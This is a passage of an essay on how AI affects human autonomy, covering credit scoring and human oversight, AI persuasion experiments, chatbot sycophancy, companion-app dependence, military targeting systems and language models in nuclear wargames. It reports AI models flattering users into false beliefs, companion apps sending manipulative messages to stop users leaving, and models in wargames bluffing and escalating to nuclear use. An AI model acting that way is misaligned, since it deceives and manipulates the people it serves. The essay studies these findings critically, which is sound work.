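On this reasoning, the company's score counts as a decision because the clerk habitually follows it. EU law forbids fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, except in some cases, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the applicant can ask for a person to step in and can contest the result.

The Court settled what the scoring company owes her, but the bank can also be responsible. *Ethical Consequences of Autonomous AI* (Lo Presti, 2020) describes a view on which an agent is someone others can hold to account, and not merely a cause of what happened. On this view, people are also committed to whatever follows from their commitments, whether or not they know it or like it. When head office adopted the cut-off, it committed itself to refusing everyone below 600, including a woman it had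 never heard of. That seems to me the right answer about blame, but it doesn't change the fact that nobody has considered her case.

In paragraphs 102 to 105 of *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV fears that institutions will fully delegate decisions about jobs, credit and public services to systems that lack "compassion, mercy, forgiveness, and above all, the hope that people are able to change". He argues that if nobody is responsible for selecting who is worthy, empathy and political responsibility disappear, and the appearance of neutrality makes the injustice hard to object to. He concludes that AI isn't morally neutral, because its makers have already chosen what it measures, ignores and optimises. In his view, a system that excludes people without appeal is therefore more than a tool to be used well. He asks that identifiable people, from designers to users, be required to justify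 decisions, monitor them and remedy any harm.

The point about mercy is weaker than the one about responsibility, because a bank can be merciful or merciless with or without computers. One that uses computer scores could still tell its clerks to review everyone who scores between 580 and 600. Clerks may also show more mercy to applicants who remind them of themselves. But if nobody has to give the applicant a reason, she can't correct a mistake in her record or show that she has changed, even if the scores are very accurate on average.

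### Putting a person back in

The usual remedy is to have a person review the system's output. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) sets a demanding standard for such review, which grew out of debates about autonomous weapons. People must understand how the system reaches its decisions and be able to change the result, and others must be able to trace responsibility to them. A clerk who sees only "598: refuse" and has no authority to lend falls far short of this standard.

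Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed this requirement for credit scoring until 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

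Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly can't do what such policies require. They tend not to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and telling them about automation bias doesn't reliably correct it. He also thought the policies could make things worse, because the promise of a human reviewer makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system and then blame the reviewer when it fails. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. Article 14 doesn't go that far, since it requires that people be able to step in but doesn't set how many errors they must catch.

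Reviewers can also do damage when they do step in. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot overrode 20 per cent of its wrong answers and 7 per cent of its right ones. Suppose reviewers at a bank behaved in the same way, and the system was wrong in 50 out of 1,000 decisions. They would correct 10 of the mistakes and spoil about 67 of the 950 good decisions. If $e$ is the system's error rate, review improves accuracy only when

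$$0.20\,e > 0.07\,(1-e)$$

which means that the system has to be wrong more than about 26 per cent of the time. Loan decisions aren't puzzles, and trained reviewers may well do better than this. Still, the more accurate a system is, the more good decisions there are for a careless reviewer to spoil.

Other evidence favours human review. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made the software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But when people alone were better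 than the AI, the combination tended to do better still.

These results suggest that review works when the reviewer has information the system lacks. The hotline staff had information from the calls as well as the score. A clerk who hears about the hospital stay also has more to add than one who only looks at the number again. So the shopkeeper would gain more from a right to be heard than from a second person who checks her file without speaking to her.

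### Whether it is a loss

Many people would say that this gives human judgment too much credit. Budzyń and colleagues note that about a quarter of endoscopists don't reach the recommended detection rate, so a patient might reasonably prefer an average doctor with AI to an average doctor without it. Human decisions can also be arbitrary. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same cases separately. Two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55 per cent, though executives had expected about 10. With that much variation, our applicant might get her loan from one clerk but not from another.

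This is a good reason to let a system produce the first answer, and it may be decisive where errors can kill people. But it doesn't justify denying people an appeal, because a bank can use an accurate score and still have someone listen to people who think their score is wrong.

Another reply is that people have always relied on experts. Most patients can't check their doctor's reasoning any more than they can check a language model's, yet they don't seem to lose their autonomy by taking the doctor's advice. But their trust is reasonable partly because other doctors can spot a bad doctor. If doctors come to rely on the same system and lose the skill of working without it, patients lose that protection. This is the right thing to worry about, though the colonoscopy study is too weak to show that it is happening.

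Delegation can also give people more autonomy. Someone who lets software fill in her tax return gains an evening for something she cares about, and if she can take the task back next year, she has lost very little. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what she gets and whether she wanted to keep the skill. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study did badly on both counts, because on average they learned less and saved no significant time. In the case of the woman who wants to open a shop, the bank did the delegating, not her, and it gained the time saved.

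### What written rules already did

Most of what happened to her could have happened decades ago. Lenders have long used tables that give applicants a set number of points for owning a home or for years in the same job. A clerk who always follows such a table would also refuse her at 598. The SCHUFA ruling would apply to a table too, if a computer added up the points, because it depends on what the lender does with the score and not on how sophisticated the method is. Being subject to a decision that no person made is therefore not a distinct risk in itself.

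One advantage of a points table is that anyone with a copy can find the two missing points, while with some learned scores nobody may be able to tell her what she would have to change. The SCHUFA case shows that secrecy can leave an applicant just as uninformed. A court can order a company to hand over its table, but no order can produce a simple reason for a learned score if there isn't one.

For people who hand over their own judgment, chatbots differ from older software mainly in how much of the task they can take over. A pocket calculator does the sum, but its user still has to decide which sum to do and notice if the answer is absurd. Shaw and Nave contrast this limited outsourcing with surrender. A chatbot can choose the sum, do it and explain why the answer makes sense, which leaves the user with much less to practise on.

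Written rules also always left some cases for people to decide. Nobody could write a rule for reading a letter about a hospital stay, so letters, appeals and odd cases went to a member of staff. A language model can read the letter, weigh it against the score and send a courteous reply, so the bank no longer needs anyone for those cases either. The applicant may then never reach a person, which is a distinct risk because it depends on functional understanding that a points table lacks. The same ability could help her, since a model that reads every letter carefully might approve a loan that an overworked clerk would have refused. But if the model gets it wrong, she needs to reach someone with the authority to overrule it, and the bank now has less reason to employ such a person.

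## How a system that understands people can steer them

Suppose the bank's model reads the letter about the hospital stay, approves the woman's loan and then offers her insurance that would cover the repayments if she fell ill again. She replies that she can't afford any extras. The model could drop the offer, or it could work out from the letter that illness frightens her more than the premium does, and ask who would run the shop if she spent another month in hospital. It can press the point if she hesitates, or apologise and offer a discount if she gets annoyed.

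A system steers someone by inferring what she believes and wants, writing a message to suit, and using each reply to adjust the next message. A bank doesn't have to program these steps, because an instruction to sell insurance may be enough. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models adapt their arguments to the person they are talking to, includes a dialogue in which a client complains that "protest blocks traffic and bothers my friends". The model stops arguing from abstract principles and explains what protests achieve in practice, and the client starts to reconsider.

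Developers can also train a system to get better at this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used 56,283 conversations to train a second model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A_t} r(h_t, a)$$

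Here $h_t$ is the conversation so far, $A_t$ is the set of possible replies and $r$ is the predicted shift. The method made open-source models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive, but commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. It requires functional understanding at most, since the second model only has to predict a number.

### Persuasion and manipulation

If the model tells the woman what the policy costs, what it covers and how often people claim on it, it is persuading her with reasons. She can check them, ask for more or decide that they don't apply to her. It manipulates her if it bypasses her judgment, for example by inventing a deadline or by waiting until late evening because her earlier replies showed that she gives in when she is tired. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits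 weaknesses in how someone makes decisions.

Only manipulation clearly violates autonomy. A doctor who persuades a smoker to quit changes what the smoker wants, but the smoker could weigh the doctor's reasons, so the new aim is his own. A customer who buys insurance because her bank invented a deadline is serving the bank's aim, and she would object if she knew the deadline was fake.

Many cases fall in between. The question about another month in hospital is fair, since she might well fall ill again, but it is also a way to frighten her. A rough test is whether the message would still work if she knew why the model had chosen it. The price of the policy would matter to her just as much, but the invented deadline would no longer persuade her. The test isn't perfect, because a charity's photograph of a hungry child still moves people who know why the charity chose it.

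### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with highly skilled human persuaders. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Across all four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations.

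| Who did the persuading | Number | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but no more than chance could explain. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive person, a coached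 debater, shifted opinions by 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments.

The fourth experiment used real money. After talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable (95 per cent confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

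Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision people made about four and a half months later.

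The experiments also favored the AI. Everyone typed, whereas canvassers usually talk. The researchers paid people to take part in the conversations, while a voter at home could close the window after one message. But a growing amount of real persuasion happens by text, and the debaters had far more help than most campaigners get.

### Tailoring or volume

The AI's success might seem to show that it understood each person better than the debaters did. But tailoring only helps if different messages work on different people. Suppose half the bank's customers worry about illness and half about money. A message about illness sells the insurance to 30 per cent of the customers who worry about illness and 5 per cent of those who worry about money. A message about price sells it to 5 per cent of the customers who worry about illness and 20 per cent of those who worry about money. If the bank sends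 everyone the message about illness, 17.5 per cent buy. If it knows what each customer worries about, it can send the better message each time, and 25 per cent buy:

$$\frac{30 + 20}{2} - \frac{30 + 5}{2} = 7.5$$

So knowing its customers raises the share the bank persuades by 7.5 percentage points. Suppose the bank then finds a factual message that persuades 26 per cent of both groups. Sending it to everyone would persuade more people than tailoring did. Knowing the customers would still help, because the message about illness works slightly better than the factual one on people who fear illness, but it would add only 2 points.

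In political persuasion, using facts seems to matter more than tailoring the message to the person. In 2025 experiments with 76,977 people, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the person, including their opinion and reasons for it, and sometimes their age, gender and party. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalizing added more than 1 point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points, compared with just telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

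The later experiments support the same conclusion. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion ($R^2 = 0.89$). Because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, it doesn't prove that making more claims gave the AI its lead, but that is the most likely explanation.

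Other research has found more evidence that tailoring works. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, although other large studies found that tailoring added little to a good generic message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones.

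A chatbot that knows nothing about someone in advance can still tailor its answers to her replies, and these comparisons don't exclude that kind of tailoring. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that advantage may come from answering people's objections, but a conversation also has room for more claims. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare a chatbot that responds to what people write with one that makes just as many claims but ignores what they write.

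Present evidence suggests that a model's persuasiveness depends more on understanding the topic than on understanding the person, at least in a single political conversation. The model has to know the debate well enough to produce dozens of relevant claims in a few minutes. This looks like persuading people by giving them reasons, which is less sinister than a machine reading their hidden fears.

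But people seem unable to tell good reasons from bad ones at that speed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that people were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false. In the earlier experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, since explicitly telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

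Someone who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes has about 23 seconds for each, including the time she spends typing. This isn't manipulation as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it, because the influence isn't hidden. But giving someone reasons respects her judgment only if she has a chance to weigh them.

### Asking the chatbot to decide

In these experiments, the AI was following instructions to change people's minds. But in ordinary use, people often ask a chatbot to decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

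The researchers rated each conversation on whether it could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or take over actions that ought to express the user's values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, for example, failing to correct a wrong statistic was mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot was severe. For value judgments, occasionally asking for Claude's opinion on a moral question was mild, and trusting only its ethical guidance was severe. For actions, handing over many decisions in different parts of life was severe.

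Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still mean 76,000 such conversations a day. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one measure, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

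These ratings measure the potential for harm. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted a false belief and relied on it in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true figures could be higher, because few people come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong.

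They could also be lower. When Sharma and colleagues checked the model's ratings against human ones, over 95 per cent were within one level, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate matters a great deal. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent.

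Users tended to like the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those classed as moderate or severe got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values got worse ratings than average, probably because those users realized what they had done, while users who still held a false belief didn't know it was false.

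This matters because developers use people's preferences to train chatbots. The usual problem in these conversations was flattery. A user looked for agreement, Claude agreed, and the user built on its answer. Nobody at Anthropic wanted anyone to believe in a government plot, but a system can learn to confirm such beliefs if training rewards whatever users like, much as Harari says social media algorithms learned to spread outrage. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score replies during training and found that it neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged this behaviour.

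Letting Claude word an awkward email isn't necessarily a loss for the sender, just as letting software fill in a tax return isn't. It is a loss if the email says something she doesn't mean, and only she can judge whether it does.

### Dependence and deaths

Some people come to rely on a chatbot for company as well as advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some of the models had access to earlier conversations or a profile of the user, and others had neither. How close people felt to the model depended more on repeated use than on whether it had this information. As with political arguments, personal information seems to matter less than people assume.

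*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on stronger attachments to chatbots. An analysis of 582 online posts about the companion chatbot Replika found that some users felt obliged to look after its supposed needs, sometimes ahead of their own. In a study of 1,131 users of Character.AI, another companion service, people who used it for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, especially if they used it heavily. But lonely people may be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot, so the study doesn't show that using one lowers wellbeing.

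The review also describes companion apps that sent manipulative messages to keep users talking when they said they were leaving. This violates autonomy more clearly than anything in the political experiments, because it exploits a person's attachment to stop them from doing what they have just decided to do. One app in that research didn't send such messages, so companies can evidently build a companion without them.

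Several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative died by suicide. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant over months of use, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him harmful information. They also allege that OpenAI designed the product in ways that encouraged dependence. In November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use.

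An earlier case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who had used Character.AI heavily before he died in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of his mother's claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, though a settlement doesn't establish that a chatbot caused a death.

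Cause is very hard to establish in such cases, because suicide usually has several causes and people already in danger may turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else or find it easier to talk to. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate shows how many people in distress use the product, but it doesn't show how many of them it harms or helps. Freire and colleagues suggest that emotional dependence may make an unsafe reply more dangerous, because advice from a trusted confidant carries more weight. That possibility is reason enough to take precautions, even if the number of deaths remains unknown.

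### Mistaking a chatbot for a person

Dependence of this kind is the best support for a general argument that Freire and colleagues take from the work of Marchegiani. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talking to conversational AI is likely to make people falsely believe that it has some human attributes.
2. Such false beliefs undermine people's autonomy.
3. So talking to conversational AI is likely to undermine people's autonomy.

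The second premise rests on the idea that people with these beliefs apply the norms of human relationships where they don't fit, so their actions no longer match their intentions. A Replika user who stays up late because the chatbot seems lonely intends to comfort somebody, but if the chatbot feels nothing, she has lost sleep without comforting anyone.

The second premise is too broad. Someone who thinks a chatbot enjoys sorting her recipes is probably wrong, but she still gets her recipes sorted. A false belief undermines autonomy only when a person's actions depend on it, so the argument supports a narrower conclusion about people who make sacrifices for a chatbot or trust it as they would a friend.

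It also isn't clear that chatbots influence people because people believe they have humanlike minds. The review cites a study in which people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice, but people who thought it was conscious weren't. Crediting it with knowledge may not be a mistake, if functional understanding is enough for knowledge. Freire and colleagues think the argument gives grounds for concern, but they warn that there is still no controlled, long-term research to show how much harm comes from seeing chatbots as human, or whether the effects last.

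### Adverts, feeds and con artists

Advertisers tried to steer people long before chatbots existed. An advert can reach millions of people, but it can't answer someone who says she can't afford the product. A recommendation algorithm does respond to people, by recording what they click on and adjusting what it shows them next. Akbulut and colleagues cite research suggesting that such systems can shape people's preferences as well as serve them. But these algorithms choose among existing posts and videos, and can't create a new one to address one person's doubts.

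A con artist can do everything the bank's model did. He finds out what his victim fears, tells her what she wants to hear, watches how she reacts and changes his story. He may well be better at it than any present AI, and he has a settled aim of his own, which the evidence doesn't establish for AI. But he has to spend his own time on each victim. Honest persuaders face the same limit. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £23 and brought in an extra 7 pence for the charity.

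A language model removes that limit. It can converse with people as a con artist does, and with as many of them as an advert reaches. This is a distinct risk because it depends on functional understanding that older software lacked and on a scale that no person can match. The size of the risk is less certain. A shift of 13 points that shrinks to 2 within a year may not change how anyone votes, unless people have such conversations often or just before an election. Fraud, however, may succeed even if the effect lasts only ten minutes.

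The risk also exists if the AI has no goals of its own. In the experiments, the researchers chose what the AI would argue for. Elsewhere, a campaign, a company or a criminal would choose. Defenders of the tool view can fairly say that whoever makes that choice is responsible. If rival campaigns use the same model, their efforts may partly cancel out, but the company that supplies it can still decide which positions it will argue for.

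## Machine decisions that kill or save

A weapon can kill someone without understanding anything and whatever she believes, while a chatbot can harm her only through what she believes or does. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly count by campaigners against mines, recorded at least 1,983 deaths from landmines and other explosive remnants of war in 2023. Most of the casualties were civilians. Machines that kill without anyone choosing the victim are therefore old, but a machine that chooses the victim itself may be new.

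### The steps of an attack

An attack has five steps. A person or machine detects a possible target, identifies what it is, selects it for attack, approves the attack and strikes.

| Step | Landmine | Guided missile | Target-recommendation system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pressure plate | Soldier | Software searching phone records, images and other data | Sensors |
| Identify | Nobody | Soldier | Software, perhaps with a human check | Software |
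| Select | Nobody | Soldier | Software proposes, officer chooses | Software |
| Approve | Nobody at the time | Soldier | Officer | Nobody at the time |
| Strike | Mine | Missile steers itself | Crew with an ordinary weapon | Weapon |

The missile here is one that a soldier locks onto a tank before firing. The last column draws on Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025), which describes software that finds a target from cameras, radar signatures and heat shapes, then fires without an operator's approval. Government experts in Geneva provisionally agreed on a similar description in November 2024. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that this description covers weapons whose components let them "identify and/or select" a target and engage it.

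A person decides to lay a landmine or launch an autonomous weapon, but nobody then approves each death it causes. Unlike a mine, which stays in one place and can kill anyone who sets it off, an autonomous weapon can search a whole district for a certain kind of person.

Suppose a drone patrols a district of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are fighters. It correctly recognises 95 per cent of the fighters and mistakes 2 per cent of the civilians for fighters. If it sees everyone, it will pick out 95 fighters and 198 civilians, so the share of its targets who are civilians is

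$$\frac{0.02 \times 9{,}900}{0.02 \times 9{,}900 + 0.95 \times 100} \approx 0.68$$

A mine on a busy path would do worse, since 99 per cent of the people who might step on it are civilians. The drone is much better than the mine at telling combatants from civilians, but it could still kill far more civilians because it has found 293 people to attack, while a mine usually goes off once. The drone's 2 per cent error rate is accurate, but an army that quoted only that figure would mislead people badly.

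Selecting targets also makes a weapon harder to predict. A mine does the same thing every time someone treads on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross drew the same contrast with a bullet, which follows a predictable path, in a statement quoted in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Its legal adviser Georgia Haines worries particularly about soldiers the law protects because they are wounded or trying to surrender. She told NPR that present systems can't understand the "contextual signals" as a person can, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Her objection is that these systems lack functional understanding. A machine that reliably recognised surrender would meet that objection, even if it had no idea what fear feels like.

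A machine can select a target without learned behaviour. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives onto any radar whose signal matches a type in its library. Misidentification isn't new either. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. People make similar mistakes even with good equipment. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board for a descending fighter and shot it down, although the ship's system correctly showed it climbing.

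The Harpy can look for radars because engineers can describe a radar signal precisely. Nobody can write such a description for fighters who dress like civilians, so armies need learned systems to identify them. Machine learning therefore extends automatic target selection from equipment to people. It also makes errors harder to predict, because an engineer can't read through a learned rule to find the kind of civilian it will mistake for a fighter.

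### Twenty seconds

The best-known claims about machines selecting targets concern Lavender, a system that can't fire weapons. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, citing six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, using signs such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people.

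According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time, and then approved it for wide use. One of them said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human" apart from being a stamp of approval. Often the only check was whether the target was a man.

One officer could review 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days at 20 seconds each, but would need nearly 13 years without a day off at an hour each. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants by the army's own standard. That standard was loose, since one source said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as militants.

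The Israeli army denied the central claim. It said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it met the legal definitions.

These accounts conflict mainly over how people used the software. A database that ranks names becomes a target list if officers treat it as one, just as a credit score becomes the lending decision if the clerk always follows it. The officers' accounts agree on a good deal, but they are anonymous, and the 20-second figure comes from one man describing one stage of the war. The army's records of how long analysts spent on each name would settle the matter, but the army hasn't published them.

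Much of the killing that Abraham described also followed from rules that people set. His sources said that commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and that the army preferred to bomb such men at home because they were easier to find there. The army said it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually. Defenders of the tool view can reasonably see the use of Lavender as officers carrying out decisions they had already made. But without Lavender, the officers would have run out of names. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a different AI system had produced 100 in a day.

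### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Armies now use such systems routinely. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, citing the Guardian, reports that Israel and the United States used AI-based targeting for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. That pace, about one target every 86 seconds, doesn't show that anyone rushed, because many officers work at once and armies prepare lists of fixed targets months ahead.

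In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on how American forces choose targets. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the guidance, a person currently starts each action, but there will be future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing the AI the department has now.

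The revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. The strike is evidence about AI only if investigators find that an AI system helped choose the target, since people have bombed schools by mistake in many wars.

It is less clear whether anyone has attacked people with a weapon that fits the table's last column. *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, in International Business Times UK, cites a DPA report in which experts say there is no evidence of this yet. Activists say that drones able to strike independently are already deployed in a few conflict zones, according to the Associated Press, but a person may still be approving each attack. In 2021 a UN panel said that drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, but it didn't establish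 that they had killed anyone that way.

Investigators can't tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person approved its final attack. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and pilots. Engineers have responded with drones that lock onto a target the pilot has chosen and fly the last few hundred metres alone. These drones are comparable to guided missiles because a person still chooses the target. A software update could let the same drone choose its own target once it loses the link, and an inspector couldn't see the difference from outside.

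### Language models in nuclear crises

Targeting systems choose whom to attack in a war that people have already started. Researchers have also tested whether language models would push towards a larger war if governments consulted them in a crisis.

The most detailed test is in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced a move of its own and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes an accident made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

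At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions. Claude tended to do what it had announced while the stakes were low and to go further than it had announced once they rose, so its early honesty made its later bluffs more effective. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline.

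This is fairly good evidence of functional understanding, because bluffing works only if a player keeps track of what the other side believes. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen in a real crisis, because there were only twenty-one games, one researcher designed them all, and the models may have treated them as fiction in which nobody dies. GPT-5.2 also behaved differently under a deadline, much as models' preferences changed when researchers added a neutral option to the scale, so a different scenario might have produced different leaders.

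Payne's games had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with older models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on many individual actions, could be more aggressive, and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), five models each ran eight imaginary countries, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Models have therefore escalated in several study designs, though how much they escalate clearly depends on the game.

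No government is known to let a language model launch weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9 to demand human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. The American, British and French votes don't show that those governments want machines to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because all three promised in 2022 to keep people in control of such decisions. A nearer danger is that a tired adviser on a deadline will ask a model for options and get a list that includes no conciliatory ones.

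### Who answers for a death

If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, someone should have to answer for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what a learning machine does. We hold people responsible for what they can foresee and control, he said, but the makers and operators of a machine that changes its behaviour by learning can't foresee what it will do.

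Robert Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could make choices they hadn't intended. The commander didn't order the attack and couldn't have predicted it. Punishing the machine is pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a just war requires that someone can be responsible for its deaths, and concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

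The natural reply is that the commander is responsible for launching a weapon she couldn't predict. An officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong and approves 1,000 names has accepted about 100 wrong ones. She doesn't know which they are, but she could foresee the deaths. Sparrow's argument is strongest for an error that nobody could have foreseen, even after careful testing. But a shell with a hidden defect can also hit a house without anyone being to blame, and few people think this makes artillery immoral in itself.

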